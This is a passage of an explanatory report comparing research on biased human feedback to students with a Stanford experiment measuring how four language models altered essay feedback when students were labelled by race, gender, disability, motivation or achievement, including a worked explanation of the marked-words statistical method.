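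However, teachers told to express high expectations became more willing to criticise Black girls' ability, which does not fit the idea that teachers always spare Black students. Criticism of ability, such as "you are weak at fractions", is not constructive because it gives a student nothing to correct. A Black girl could therefore hear more negative remarks about herself without getting more help with her work.

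A smaller analysis also suggests that Black girls and Black boys may receive different feedback. *Written Feedback as a Window into Teachers' Mindset Beliefs in Elementary Mathematics*, a paper for the American Educational Research Association's April 2026 annual meeting, covers comments by 541 teachers on students' maths work. As in the larger experiment, the researchers randomly paired the work with photographs of students of different races and genders.

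The researchers sorted the comments by what each implied about ability. A growth-oriented comment treats ability as something the student can develop, a fixed-mindset comment treats it as a permanent trait, and a neutral comment implies neither. Most teachers wrote growth-oriented comments, and fixed-mindset comments were rare. Black girls received the fewest growth-oriented comments and the most neutral ones, while Black and White boys received more growth-oriented comments.

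The researchers call these differences subtle, and how much they matter in practice depends on what the neutral comments contained. "Check your second step" is neutral, but a student may learn more from it than from "Keep going, your brain is growing!" The analysis therefore gives some evidence that teachers encourage Black girls less, but not that they give Black girls less constructive criticism. Researchers also should not report only an average for all Black students, since the results for Black boys and Black girls may differ.

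Another experiment's results were closer to Harber's pattern. In *Same Idea, Shifting Standards*, Garcia Coppersmith, Kleen and colleagues (2026) asked teachers to respond to a student's mathematical solution. There were signs that teachers affirmed a Black student's thinking more than a White student's for the same solution, and did more to help the Black student make sense of the problem. The researchers found no differences in the other aspects of teaching they measured.

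The affirmations were substantive as well as positive. A teacher who tells a student which idea was good gives that student something to build on. If teachers do this more for Black students, the White student in this experiment got the less useful response.

Experiments that asked teachers for ratings have found little racial bias in maths on average. In *Teachers' race and gender biases and the moderating effects of their beliefs*, Copur-Gencturk, Thacker and Cimpian (2023) randomly put names suggesting different races and genders on solutions to maths problems and asked 458 American teachers to rate the solutions and the students. Teachers rated the correctness of the work equally for boys and girls, but when a solution was not fully correct, they credited boys with more ability. Race made no difference to the ratings on average. Teachers who were anxious about maths tended to think White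 students had more ability than students of colour, but the evidence for this was weak.

In a 2020 experiment that Copur-Gencturk and colleagues also describe, teachers in a southern state marked Black, Hispanic and White students equally. But when a solution was partly correct, teachers of colour rated the ability of White boys higher than that of girls of colour. The researchers suggest that White teachers may have guessed the study's purpose and hidden their biases, or that teachers of colour may have absorbed stereotypes from their own experience of discrimination. They tested neither explanation. If the first is right, ratings in experiments like these partly reflect how well teachers can guess the study's purpose.

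### Lower marks for the same writing

David Quinn of the University of Southern California found clearer evidence of bias against Black children in the marking of writing. His 2020 experiment, which he describes in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, surveyed about 1,500 teachers online. It used two samples of second-grade writing that were identical except that one carried the name Dashawn, to suggest a Black child, and the other carried the name Connor, to suggest a White child.

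Quinn first asked teachers whether the writing was at grade level. According to NCTQ, the survey did not define grade level, so each teacher had to rely on their own idea of what a second-grader should be able to write. Teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to say the writing was at grade level when the student was named Dashawn.

The gap differed widely between groups of teachers. It was 8 percentage points among White teachers and 7 among women, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. There was no evidence of bias among teachers of colour or men. Almost 80% of American elementary school teachers are White and almost 90% are women. Both shares are higher than in Quinn's sample, so the average gap in real schools could be larger than 4.7 points.

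Quinn's finding about teachers' own race is the reverse of the 2020 maths result, in which teachers of colour showed the stronger bias. Research on comments doesn't settle the question, because most of it has studied White people. In *The model of threat-infused intergroup feedback*, Harber says the positive feedback bias seems to occur mainly among White teachers, though others may show it too.

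The gap nearly disappeared when teachers used a rubric, a scoring guide with specific criteria. These might include whether the child describes events in order and adds details about them. Teachers have less room to disagree about whether a particular paragraph contains a detail than about what second-graders should be able to do.

### How lower marks and kinder comments can coexist

In Quinn's experiment, White teachers gave a Black child's writing lower ratings, while in Harber's, White teachers praised a Black student's essay more and criticised it less. The teachers' race cannot explain this apparent contradiction. But Quinn measured ratings and Harber measured comments, and teachers can use one standard to rate a piece of writing and another to decide what to say about it.

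Suppose a teacher who didn't know who wrote a piece of writing would score it at 50 out of 100, the minimum for grade level. The teacher expects about 60 from a White child and about 40 from a Black child. Because writing quality is hard to judge, these expectations shift the score slightly, to 51 if the child is White and 49 if the child is Black. The teacher then rates the same writing as at grade level for the White child and just below it for the Black child.

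When writing comments, the same teacher may compare each child's work with what that child usually manages. In this invented example, the White child's 51 is nine points lower than the teacher expected, so the teacher asks for more detail. The Black child's 49 is nine points higher than expected, so the teacher writes "Great work!" The teacher's low expectation of the Black child leads to both the lower mark and the kinder comment.

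This is another example of shifting standards, which predicts different results for different kinds of scale. A teacher can apply a lower standard for "good" to some children, but grade level should mean the same thing for every child, so a stereotype is more likely to lower a grade-level rating.

Nishen and Kessels' results count against this explanation. Of their measures, the grade was the hardest to adjust to a lower standard, yet trainees who wrote only for the researchers gave the student with the Turkish name 6.5 points and the student with the German name 5.9.

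Teachers may instead have one low opinion of the work and soften it when they address the student. The teachers in Quinn's study rated writing for a researcher, while those in Harber's believed that a student would read their comments. A teacher who thinks a Black child's work is below grade level might say so in a survey but tell the child something kinder, to avoid seeming prejudiced or to protect the child's confidence.

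Nishen and Kessels tested this idea more directly than anyone else in these studies and found no sign of the low private opinion it requires. But their result does not rule it out for American teachers. Each German trainee wrote at length about two students with different names, and so had more reason to think about discrimination than Quinn's teachers, who each rated one child's writing in an online survey. A trainee determined to be fair to a student with a Turkish name may not show the assumptions that affect a quick rating. The trainees were also evaluating teenagers rather than seven- and eight-year-olds.

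Both processes may operate in the same teacher. Because of low expectations, a teacher could give a lower mark and also see mediocre work as praiseworthy. The teacher might then hold back some of the remaining criticism to avoid seeming prejudiced.

In these experiments, bias was most likely to appear where unclear criteria left more room for assumptions about the student, whether those assumptions helped or hurt. Harber's teachers and the German trainees treated students alike on mechanics but not on content. Quinn's teachers showed almost no bias with a rubric but did with a vague scale. The maths teachers rated boys' and girls' solutions as equally correct but gave different ratings when they estimated the students' ability.

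A rubric may therefore make marks fairer without making comments fairer. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of teachers a rubric and asking every teacher for both a mark that goes only into the school's records and a comment that goes to the child.

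## Human feedback to women, students with learning disabilities and unmotivated students

Psychologists first studied positive feedback bias and feedback withholding bias as responses to race. Tan and colleagues found that language models also changed their comments for students described as female, learning-disabled or unmotivated, but there is less evidence on how people give feedback to these groups. In several experiments people gave women inflated feedback, but a much larger experiment on essays found no difference between men and women. Research on learning disability has mostly measured teachers' emotions and expectations rather than their comments. The main psychological theory predicts that people will reproach unmotivated students, whereas the models praised them more.

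### White lies about a poor essay

Cornell University's *Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (2020) describes an experiment in which Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas compared what people thought of an essay with what they told its author. Participants first graded two poorly written essays, knowing the authors only by the initials AB and SB. Only the researchers saw these grades. Participants then learned that the authors were called Andrew and Sarah, and used an online chat to send each of them a grade and comments on improving the essay.

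Participants told Andrew roughly the grade they had given him in private. They told Sarah a grade nearly a full letter higher than the one they had given her in private, and gave her more positive comments than they gave Andrew.

The private grade lets researchers measure inflation separately for each author. In a made-up example, a participant privately gives Andrew's essay 62 and Sarah's 58, then tells Andrew 62 and Sarah 67. The final grades alone would show a gap of five points, but the participant added nine points to Sarah's grade and none to Andrew's.

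However, between the first grade and the second, participants both learned the author's gender and began addressing the author directly. A participant who sincerely thought better of the essay after learning that a woman wrote it would give the same grades as one who told a white lie. In Germany, Nishen and Kessels avoided this problem by showing both groups the student's name.

Participants' comments afterwards suggest that they told white lies. HRM Online, an Australian trade magazine, reports that 65% of the 68 students in the experiment admitted changing their evaluation when they had to give it to the writers. But they thought they had been equally truthful with Sarah and Andrew. They apparently knew they had softened their evaluations but didn't notice they had done it more for one writer.

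Other research also suggests that knowing someone's gender does little to change opinions of their work. In *Is the evaluation of performance gender specific?*, Franzen and Wöhner (2026) showed about 6,000 people a two-minute presentation by a man or a woman, and the presenter's gender did not influence their evaluations. Because these viewers were not giving feedback to the presenter, the result does not rule out a bias that appears only when people address a woman directly.

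In another study by Jampol and Zayas, 182 participants read a manager's real opinion of an underperforming employee and then the feedback the manager gave, which ranged from harsh and truthful to kind and untrue. When the feedback was at the kind end, participants overwhelmingly guessed that the employee was a woman. This shows that people believe women hear more white lies, which is weaker evidence than observing people tell those lies.

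The findings support a positive feedback bias more clearly than a feedback withholding bias, because Sarah's higher grade and extra compliments do not show that she received fewer corrections than Andrew.

### Why people might be kinder to women

Jampol, Rattan and Wolf (2023), in *A Bias Toward Kindness Goals in Performance Feedback to Women (vs. Men)*, studied people's goals when giving feedback. They first analysed real evaluations of 423 MBA students by 4,842 supervisors, mentors, colleagues and subordinates. The researchers explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Managers are Kinder to Women in Workplace Reviews* that evaluators put more weight on kindness when writing to women than to men, but the same weight on candour. Their comments to women had a more positive tone and a smaller share of negative emotion words, though they did not report being more positive.

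The women may have worked differently from the men, but the researchers also ran five experiments with a total of 1,589 people. In a typical experiment, participants imagined giving feedback to an underperforming employee called either Andrew or Sarah and said what their priorities would be. They prioritized kindness more for Sarah, and male and female participants did so equally.

Jampol and colleagues attribute this to a stereotype that women are warmer than men. They found no difference between Sarah and Andrew in how competent participants thought they were, how much participants expected of them or wanted to protect them, or how much participants worried about appearing prejudiced. In the last experiment, managers rated kind feedback as more helpful for Sarah than for Andrew, and candid feedback as equally helpful for both.

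People can want to be kinder without withholding criticism. The experiments on priorities also used imaginary employees, and the feedback people write may differ from what they say they would aim for.

Leah Sheppard and colleagues found a larger role for the fear of appearing prejudiced, according to Washington State University's *Fear of appearing prejudiced can inhibit accurate performance feedback to women* (2024). Their 486 participants read a description of an employee of unstated gender and chose the feedback statements they considered most honest and accurate. About a week later, they read the same description with a man's or woman's name added and chose again. As in Jampol and Zayas' experiment, each person's first choices served as a baseline for the second.

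Participants with a stronger external motivation to avoid appearing prejudiced felt a greater need to protect the female employee from harm. Those who felt more protective then chose more positive feedback than they had chosen when the employee's gender was not specified. This was true of both male and female participants.

The two teams seem to disagree about fear of appearing prejudiced because they asked different questions. Jampol and colleagues asked whether people worry more, on average, when the employee is a woman, while Sheppard's team asked whether the people who worry most are also the most protective and positive. Croft and Schmader's first study showed that an average can hide such differences between people. Like Croft and Schmader, Sheppard's team measured motivation without changing it, so the link may not be causal.

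Sheppard's team looked for the same bias outside the laboratory, in three years of *Rolling Stone* album reviews. Among albums with the same star rating, critics devoted more words to praise when the solo artist was a woman. This is weak evidence about feedback, because the albums also differed in other ways and critics write for readers, not to help artists improve.

### A larger experiment with no gender difference

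*Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026), a working paper from New York University Abu Dhabi, reports an online experiment with real authors and a far larger sample. The participants were British and took part in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. 847 people each wrote a short essay inspired by an image and chose a male or female alias to match their gender. Then 1,560 evaluators each graded ten essays from 1 to 5 and wrote about one of them, which a computer picked at random.

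Most evaluators wrote comments to the author, knowing the author would read them but not see the grade they gave. Another 123 explained their grade in confidence. The researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5, to score the tone of every text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive).

Evaluators were kinder in feedback that the writer would read than in confidential comments. For essays graded 1 or 2, the average tone was about 0 in the feedback and about −0.4 in the confidential comments. The gap was smaller for essays graded 3 and disappeared for the best essays, which had little to criticize.

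This kindness did not clearly depend on gender. Feedback to women was 0.08 standard deviations more positive than feedback to men whose essays had received the same grade, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results make a gap of more than about 0.2 standard deviations unlikely. The gap was also no larger for weak essays, which matters because Jampol and Zayas had used only weak essays.

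The researchers also ran a counterfactual test with 857 pieces of feedback on a shared set of essays. Some evaluators saw the author's alias, and the others saw no name. Revealing the author's gender did not significantly change the tone of feedback to women or men, and it did not affect grades. This test controls for essay quality better than the first comparison, but it is less precise and could miss a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

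It is harder to say whether evaluators inflated their opinions more for women, which is what Jampol and Zayas measured. That requires a comparison with the confidential comments, of which there were only 123. The estimated difference was close to zero, but the data would also fit a moderate difference in either direction.

Benoît and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier researchers might have found a bias when their own study did not. Jampol and Zayas' participants believed they were in a live chat (the experimenters had programmed the replies), and it may be harder to be blunt with a woman who can answer immediately. The people who evaluated MBA students already knew them. The British evaluators were not chatting with the people they evaluated and did not know them. Benoît and colleagues call these explanations speculative because they did not test them.

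The grading instructions may matter too. Evaluators received four criteria, including structure and spelling, and earned £0.50 each time their grade matched the one the others gave most often. The criteria and payment may have kept their attention on the essay, as the rubric seems to have done in Quinn's experiment.

The British experiment is the better guide to written comments that a stranger reads later, because it was larger and the authors were real. Jampol and Zayas' experiment is closer to a conversation, but it had only 68 participants and one pair of names. A teacher's comments on an essay fall between the two, since they are written and read later, but the teacher knows the student.

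Equal tone also does not prove that women and men received equal amounts of constructive criticism.

Unlike most researchers in this field, Benoît and colleagues also measured how writers responded to the feedback. The writers predicted their average grade before and after reading the comments. For every point by which the evaluator's hidden grade differed from their first prediction, they moved their prediction about 0.45 points towards it. The shift was almost the same for men and women. Writers seem to have expected some politeness in the comments and allowed for it.

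That is reassuring when everyone receives the same amount of kindness. If evaluators are kinder to only one group, its members can't correct for this unless they know about it. No reader can work out from a polite remark which criticism the evaluator left out. Writers who received more concrete advice improved their essays more when they had the chance to revise.

### Boys, girls and school subjects

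*Well done (for someone of your gender)!* (Schuster, Narciss and Bilz, 2021) reports three experiments that tested whether German trainee teachers apply a lower standard to girls in maths and to boys in German, the subjects in which stereotypes favour the other sex.

In the first experiment, 327 trainees each marked a third-grader's test in one of the two subjects. The answers were identical, but half of the trainees thought a boy had written them and half thought a girl had. Trainees gave points for each problem and then an overall grade, with no fixed rule for converting points into grades. Those who believed the stereotypes gave girls better grades in maths and boys better grades in German for the same number of points, which is the pattern that shifting standards would produce.

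More surprisingly, trainees wrote more feedback to children whose sex is stereotyped as weaker in the subject, and most of the extra words were criticism and advice. So a girl could receive a generous maths grade along with more suggestions about what to practise. This is nearly the opposite of a feedback withholding bias, and it suggests that low expectations can lead a teacher to offer more help.

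However, the method made withheld criticism hard to detect. Trainees had separate boxes for what the child had mastered and what still needed work, which prompted everyone to write some criticism. The researchers treated an empty box as missing data, so a trainee who held back all criticism would not have counted as giving less. They also measured feedback only by word count, even though thirty words may explain one mistake or list five.

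The two later experiments were inconclusive. In the second, 137 trainees each marked four tests and wrote less as they got tired. Because of an error in the order of the names, the researchers could not separate the effect of tiredness from that of gender. In the third, 210 trainees read either that average sex differences in verbal ability had been proven or that they had not, then marked German tests by a boy and a girl. The planned analysis found no bias in grades, but an unplanned analysis that adjusted for points showed the expected pattern.

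Feedback in the third experiment again depended on order. The boy gained more from coming first than the girl did, which Schuster and colleagues count as support for their first result. But this effect came mainly from trainees who had read that boys and girls do not differ. If a stereotype about boys' language skills had caused the longer comments, the effect should have been stronger in the other group.

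Classroom observers have mostly found that boys receive more negative attention than girls. Schuster and colleagues point out that much of this attention is reprimands for behaviour, though some observers of maths lessons also found that teachers criticised boys' work more. These observations cannot show how much of the difference comes from teachers' bias and how much from what the children did.

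### Learning disability and explanations for failure

Research on learning disability started from a different theory, the psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory. It holds that how people react to a failure depends on what they think caused it. Two causes matter most when a student fails a test.

| Teacher's explanation | Can the student control it? | Will it last? | Predicted reaction |
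|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | No | Yes | Pity, little blame, and an expectation of more failure |
| Low effort | Yes | Not necessarily | Anger and reproach, but more hope of success if the student tries |

Suppose two boys each get 4 out of 20 on a spelling test. The teacher believes one studied every evening and the other never opened the book. According to the theory, the teacher will comfort the first boy and scold the second, but will also think the second is more likely to pass next time if he studies.

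A learning disability such as dyslexia is a specific difficulty and does not imply low general ability. Clark (1997), in *Teacher Response to Learning Disability*, tested whether teachers nevertheless react to the label as they would to low ability. In the study, 97 elementary school teachers read about hypothetical boys who had failed a test, some of whom had a learning disability. For each boy with a learning disability, Clark compared teachers' reactions to him with their reactions to a boy of the same ability and effort without one.

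In most cases, teachers rewarded the boy with the disability more and punished him less. They felt less anger and more pity towards him, and were more likely to expect him to fail again. Because the boys were matched, the teachers' beliefs about ability and effort cannot easily explain the difference. Teachers treated the disability label as a further cause of failure, one for which they did not blame the boy.

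Rewarding a boy more after the same failure resembles positive feedback bias. But Clark's study covered only boys, and its teachers rated their reactions to a short description instead of commenting on an essay. A teacher who pities a student might leave out criticism or explain the same mistake more patiently.

In *Stigma of a Label* (2013), Dara Shifrer studied real students, using a national survey of American high schoolers. She found that teachers expected students labelled with a learning disability to go less far in education than unlabelled students with similar achievement and behaviour. This was not an experiment, and teachers may have known about difficulties that the survey missed, but the result agrees with Clark's finding that teachers expected more failure.

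In *Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Oveis and Jampol, 2017), participants evaluated a poorly written essay and gave feedback to its author. Those whom the researchers had led to feel compassion for the author gave more inflated feedback. In a second study, so did people who were more compassionate by temperament. They did so partly because they cared more about sparing the author emotional harm.

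Together, these results suggest that a teacher who learns that a student has a learning disability may feel sorry for the student and therefore overstate the quality of the work. Clark tested whether the label leads to sympathy, and Lupoli and colleagues tested whether sympathy leads to inflated feedback. The two studies used different people and tasks, and neither tested both steps. Sympathy also did little to explain leniency towards Black students, so feedback may be inflated for different reasons in different groups.

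Teachers' reactions to the label may depend on where they work, so Clark's results may not apply everywhere. Woodcock and Jiang (2013), in *Teachers' causal attributional responses of students with learning disabilities in China*, surveyed 103 elementary and secondary school teachers and found that they responded in much the same way to students with and without learning disabilities.

### Students who do not try

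Attribution theory predicts that a teacher will respond to an unmotivated student's failure with anger and reproach if the teacher thinks the student could choose to work harder, and so sees the failure as under the student's control. If the teacher instead blames trouble at home or a badly taught class, the theory predicts sympathy.

Woodcock studied how Canadian trainee teachers responded to students' effort and learning disabilities in combination. The more effort students made, the less the trainees' feedback, frustration and sympathy differed between those with and without a learning disability. If these trainees were gentler with labelled students, as Clark's teachers were, they seem to have treated the label partly as an excuse for not trying, which hard-working students need less.

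A teacher can be annoyed with a student without putting it in writing. The maths teachers in Copur-Gencturk and colleagues' experiment rarely criticised effort, but nobody had told them that the student was unmotivated. The British evaluators' kindness towards people who wrote weak essays suggests that teachers' written comments would be milder than their private reactions.

A reproach such as "You clearly didn't bother" is not constructive criticism. Attribution theory predicts the tone of a teacher's response much better than it predicts how many useful corrections it contains.

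Even with these qualifications, the comparison between people and language models does not hold for unmotivated students. The models in Tan and colleagues' study gave more praise to students labelled "unmotivated", while attribution theory predicts less warmth towards a student who could try but does not. A teacher might still praise such a student in the hope of restoring some interest in the work, but this would be a deliberate teaching strategy rather than a result of fear of appearing prejudiced or pity for a lack of ability.

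## How the Stanford experiment tested AI feedback with changed student descriptions

Tan, Phalen and Demszky sent 600 essays to four language models, pairing each essay with different descriptions of the student, twelve in all. They could reuse the same essay because a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the new prompt contains it. A person who has commented on an essay by "Sarah" cannot forget it and comment afresh as if "Andrew" had written it, so experiments with human readers have to compare different readers or different essays.

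### Essays, models and labels

The essays came from PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2022) describe the collection in *The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and understanding argumentative and discourse elements*. They built it to help developers write software that recognises claims, evidence and other parts of an argument. They kept only essays of at least 150 words in which at least 75% of the words were correctly spelled. The average essay has about 400 words.

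The collection records every writer's gender and race and, for most writers, whether they were learning English and whether they had a disability. Researchers can therefore distinguish the student described in a prompt from the student who wrote the essay. The first release lacked the overall quality scores that the Stanford analysis needs. The second release, PERSUADE 2.0, also supports research on writing quality, according to *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*.

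Tan and colleagues used 300 essays by eighth-graders for each of two assignments. According to The Hechinger Report, one asked whether schools should require community service, and the other asked whether aliens had created a hill on Mars.

The experiment used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer GPT-4o, and two models from Meta, the small Llama-3.1 8B and the much larger Llama-3.3 70B. All four date from 2024 or earlier. "70B" and "8B" give the Llama models' sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the Llama models and rerun the same versions, but OpenAI can withdraw its models at any time.

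The researchers gave each model the basic teacher prompt on its own and then with each label in turn, such as "The student is Asian". The achievement labels described the student as performing below or above academic standards. No prompt combined labels, so the study did not test how a model responds to, for example, a Black girl with a learning disability.

Each of the 600 essays went to each of the four models 13 times, once as a baseline and once with each of the twelve labels, which produced 31,200 sets of comments.

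The researchers looked for words that were distinctive of the feedback for each of eight labels. They compared six of the labels with an opposite or contrasting label, and the other two with the baseline.

| Label | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Black | White |
| Hispanic | White |
| Asian | White |
| Female | Male |
| Low-achieving | High-achieving |
| Unmotivated | Motivated |
| English language learner | No label (baseline) |
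| Learning disability | No label (baseline) |

If "great" is more common in feedback to students described as unmotivated than in feedback to those described as motivated, the models may have praised the first group more than usual or the second group less. We cannot tell which by comparing only the two groups.

Comparing the labelled prompt with the baseline avoids this problem, but the labelled prompt both mentions a learning disability and describes the student, while the baseline does neither. Any sentence about a student might make the comments more personal. A neutral label, such as "The student is in eighth grade", would help separate the effect of mentioning the disability from the effect of describing the student at all.

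The total of 31,200 replies allows for only one per prompt. Because a model's wording is partly random, the study can show how the comments differed across hundreds of essays, but not whether a label changed the comments on any particular essay.

### Where the idea of marked words comes from

To compare this much text, Tan and colleagues looked for differences in vocabulary. They adapted a method that Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky introduced in *Marked Personas* (2023).

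The term "marked" comes from linguistics. English marks the plural "essays" with an -s and leaves the singular "essay" unmarked. Scholars later applied the idea to social groups. For example, American writers often mention that a person is Black but not that a person is White, which makes White the unmarked default.

Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions covering 15 combinations of race and gender, and looked for words that set each group apart from the default. For Black women, a word counted only if it was significantly more common in their descriptions than in those of White people, and more common than in those of men.

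The words that set Black women apart included "strength" and "resilience". Cheng and colleagues argue that these words reduce people to a stereotype, although a program that scores how positive a text sounds or a list of insults would not have flagged them. Their method can find such words because researchers do not have to list the stereotypes in advance, which also makes it useful for studying feedback that may be biased through praise.

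They checked the results with two other statistical methods, which picked out many of the same words. But their method requires researchers to decide beforehand which group is the default, and Tan and colleagues had to make the same kind of choice.

In the earlier experiment, descriptions of a Black woman and a White man should differ in some ways, since the two people would look different. The Stanford experiment avoids this problem because the essays stayed the same when the student descriptions changed.

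### How to find words that differ

For each label, the team pooled the comments and counted how often each word appeared (Tan, 2026, *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*). Simple comparisons of such counts can be misleading, as Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words* by using several methods to find the words that best distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion.

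Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's ranked "to" as the most Democratic word and "the" as the most Republican, because a tiny change in how often people use a very common word can outweigh a large change in a rarer one. Dividing the odds instead ranked rare words too high. The odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, compared with only 5.4 times for "baby" and related words.

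Monroe and colleagues recommend a method that accounts for how much evidence there is for each word. It starts with the word's odds, which are its count divided by the total count of all other words. If "great" appears 300 times in 20,000 words, its odds are 300 to 19,700. The log-odds ratio is the natural logarithm of the word's odds in one group divided by its odds in the other. It is zero if the odds are equal, positive if they are higher in the first group and negative if they are higher in the second.

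Before calculating it, researchers add imaginary occurrences of each word, called the prior, to both groups. These are proportional to the word's count in the two groups combined, so a common word gets more than a rare one. Both groups get the same additions, which makes them look more alike unless the real counts provide strong evidence of a difference.

In the formulas below, y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the groups' total word counts. The prior adds *a* occurrences of this word and *A* words in total.

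Log-odds difference = ln((y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)) − ln((y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a))

z = log-odds difference / √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a))

The square root is an estimate of how much the log-odds difference would vary by chance. The z-score is the difference divided by that estimate.

Suppose "great" appears 300 times in 20,000 words of feedback under one label and 200 times in 20,000 words under the other. The combined rate is 500 in 40,000, or 1.25%, so a prior of 2,000 words would include 25 uses of "great". Adding the prior to each set of feedback gives adjusted counts of 325 out of 22,000 and 225 out of 22,000.

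Log-odds difference = ln(325 / 21,675) − ln(225 / 21,775) ≈ 0.37

z = 0.37 / √(1/325 + 1/225) ≈ 4.3

The table compares this result with the result for a rare word, "marvellous", which appears three times under the first label and never under the second.

| | "great" | "marvellous" |
|---|---|---|
| Count under the first label | 300 | 3 |
| Count under the second label | 200 | 0 |
| Prior count | 25 | 0.15 |
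| Log-odds difference | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| z-score | 4.3 | 1.2 |

The difference for "marvellous" is about eight times as large, but it depends on only three occurrences. Without the prior, it would be infinite, because the second count is zero.

Tan and colleagues counted a word as significant if its z-score was above 1.96 or below −1.96. If a word were equally likely under both labels, chance would produce a score outside that range about 5% of the time, or less often with a strong prior. By this standard, "great" is significant and "marvellous" is not.

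The size of the prior affects the scores. If the prior were ten times as large, with 250 occurrences of "great" in 20,000 words, the log-odds difference would fall to 0.20 and the z-score to 3.2. Repeating the analysis with a different prior may therefore produce a different list of words.

### From word lists to teaching stances

For each of the eight labels, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words with the highest z-scores, leaving out any that were not significant for more than one model. They made a second list of words that were less common under the label. They then sorted the words into three categories:

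- **Content** words name the aspect of writing under discussion, such as "evidence" or "grammar".
- **Evaluative** words pass judgement on the writing, such as "excellent" or "unclear".
- **Tone** words reflect how the model addresses the student, such as "we" or "should".

The researchers used these lists and examples from the comments to describe the models' stance towards each kind of student. They called these stances Marked Pedagogies.

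Sorting the words relies on judgement, and the researchers say they drew on their classroom experience and knowledge of the field. A word's meaning can change between comments, but the counts treat "support" the same in "Your examples support your claim" and "You need to support this claim". Another team could repeat the calculation exactly but sort the words differently.

### Measuring how much of the feedback changed

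A z-score measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, but not how much of a student's feedback is affected. With enough text, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Tan and colleagues therefore also calculated a concentration, the percentage of words in a set of comments that are on a label's list of marked words. If a model writes 200 words about an essay and 12 of them are on the list for female students, the concentration is 6%.

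Researchers can calculate this figure for any set of comments, so they can compare each label in a pair with the baseline to see which one changed the feedback. As an invented example, suppose the average concentration of words from the "female" list is 5% at baseline, 8% with the female label and 4% with the male label. The gap of four percentage points between the labels then consists of a three-point rise with the female label and a one-point fall with the male label.

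The researchers estimated these changes with regression, a statistical method for measuring the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They ran a separate regression for each of the eight lists. Each included 7,200 sets of comments (600 essays, four models and three prompts) if the label had an opposite, or 4,800 if it did not.

The regressions adjusted for each essay's overall score, its writer's real characteristics, the assignment and the model. The comparison was already fair without these adjustments because every essay appeared with every label, but they made the estimates more precise. They also let the researchers compare the effect of calling a student Black, for example, with the effect of the writer actually being Black.

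The measure is partly circular. The researchers chose the words on each list because they were more common under that label, then measured how common they were in the same comments. Some words probably made the list by chance, so the increase will tend to look larger than it is. The problem is greatest for English learners and students with learning disabilities, because the researchers used the baseline both to choose the words and to measure the increase. They could avoid it by choosing the words from comments on half of the essays and measuring how common they are in comments on the other half.

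### Ruling out chance and other explanations

The researchers tested each of the many different words in the feedback. If there were 3,000 words and the labels affected none of them, about 150 would still pass the 1.96 threshold by chance.

Requiring a word to be significant for more than one model removes most of these false alarms. If chance affected each model independently, only about 22 of the 3,000 words would pass the threshold in the same direction for at least two of the four models. Ranking the words by z-score also helps, because chance produces many more scores of 2 than scores of 6.

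However, the z-score formula treats each word as an independent draw, even though a model that begins one comment with "Great start" may begin the next three the same way. Four uses of "great" in one reply are weaker evidence than one use in each of four replies, but the formula counts them the same, which can make z-scores too high.

A shuffling test would deal with both problems. For each essay and model, researchers would randomly swap or keep the labels on the two sets of comments, then recalculate every z-score. After a thousand rounds, they would know how many words usually pass the threshold by chance and could compare that number with the real result.

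Tan and colleagues checked whether their results were sensitive to sample size, assignment and model. Sample size affects which words appear on the lists. With a quarter as much text but the same rates of use and the same prior, the z-score for "great" in the example above would be about 1.9 instead of 4.3, just too low for the word to be listed.

The assignment matters because some words suit one topic better than the other. A comment about leadership fits an essay on community service better than an essay about a hill on Mars. If a label changed the feedback on only one topic, the pooled counts could make the effect look more general than it was. Two assignments are enough to reveal this problem, but not to show that the results apply to stories, lab reports or essays by older students.

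Counts pooled across the models give more weight to those that write longer comments. Tan and colleagues found evidence of marked words in all four models but did not measure how much the models differed, so a school could not use the results to pick the least biased one.

The word comparison also does not count criticisms. If a model replaced "This claim is unclear" with "What do you mean here?", "unclear" would become less common, but the comment could still point out the same weakness. Researchers also have to read the comments to find out whether a student received less constructive criticism.

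## What the models wrote to each group of students

Every label that Tan and colleagues analysed changed the models' vocabulary. Students described as Black, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received warmer comments with more words of praise. Those described as Hispanic or Asian received comments with cultural themes and advice on formal English, and those described as low achievers or English learners received more correction.

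The table shows what share of the feedback came from each label's list of marked words. The percentages leave out very common words and words from the assignment, such as "alien" and "principal".

| Label | Without a label | With the label | With the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
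| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | none |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | none |
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high-achieving) |

Without a label, words from the "Black" list made up 1.04% of the feedback. The "Black" label raised that share by 1.87 percentage points, from about one word in a hundred to about three. The "female" label had the smallest effect, adding 0.58 points to a share of 6.08%, or roughly one extra word in every 170.

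Percentages in different rows are hard to compare because each list contains different words. "Systemic" and "stereotype", from the "Black" list, are rare in comments on schoolwork, but "should" and "explain", from the "low-achieving" list, are common in any feedback on writing.

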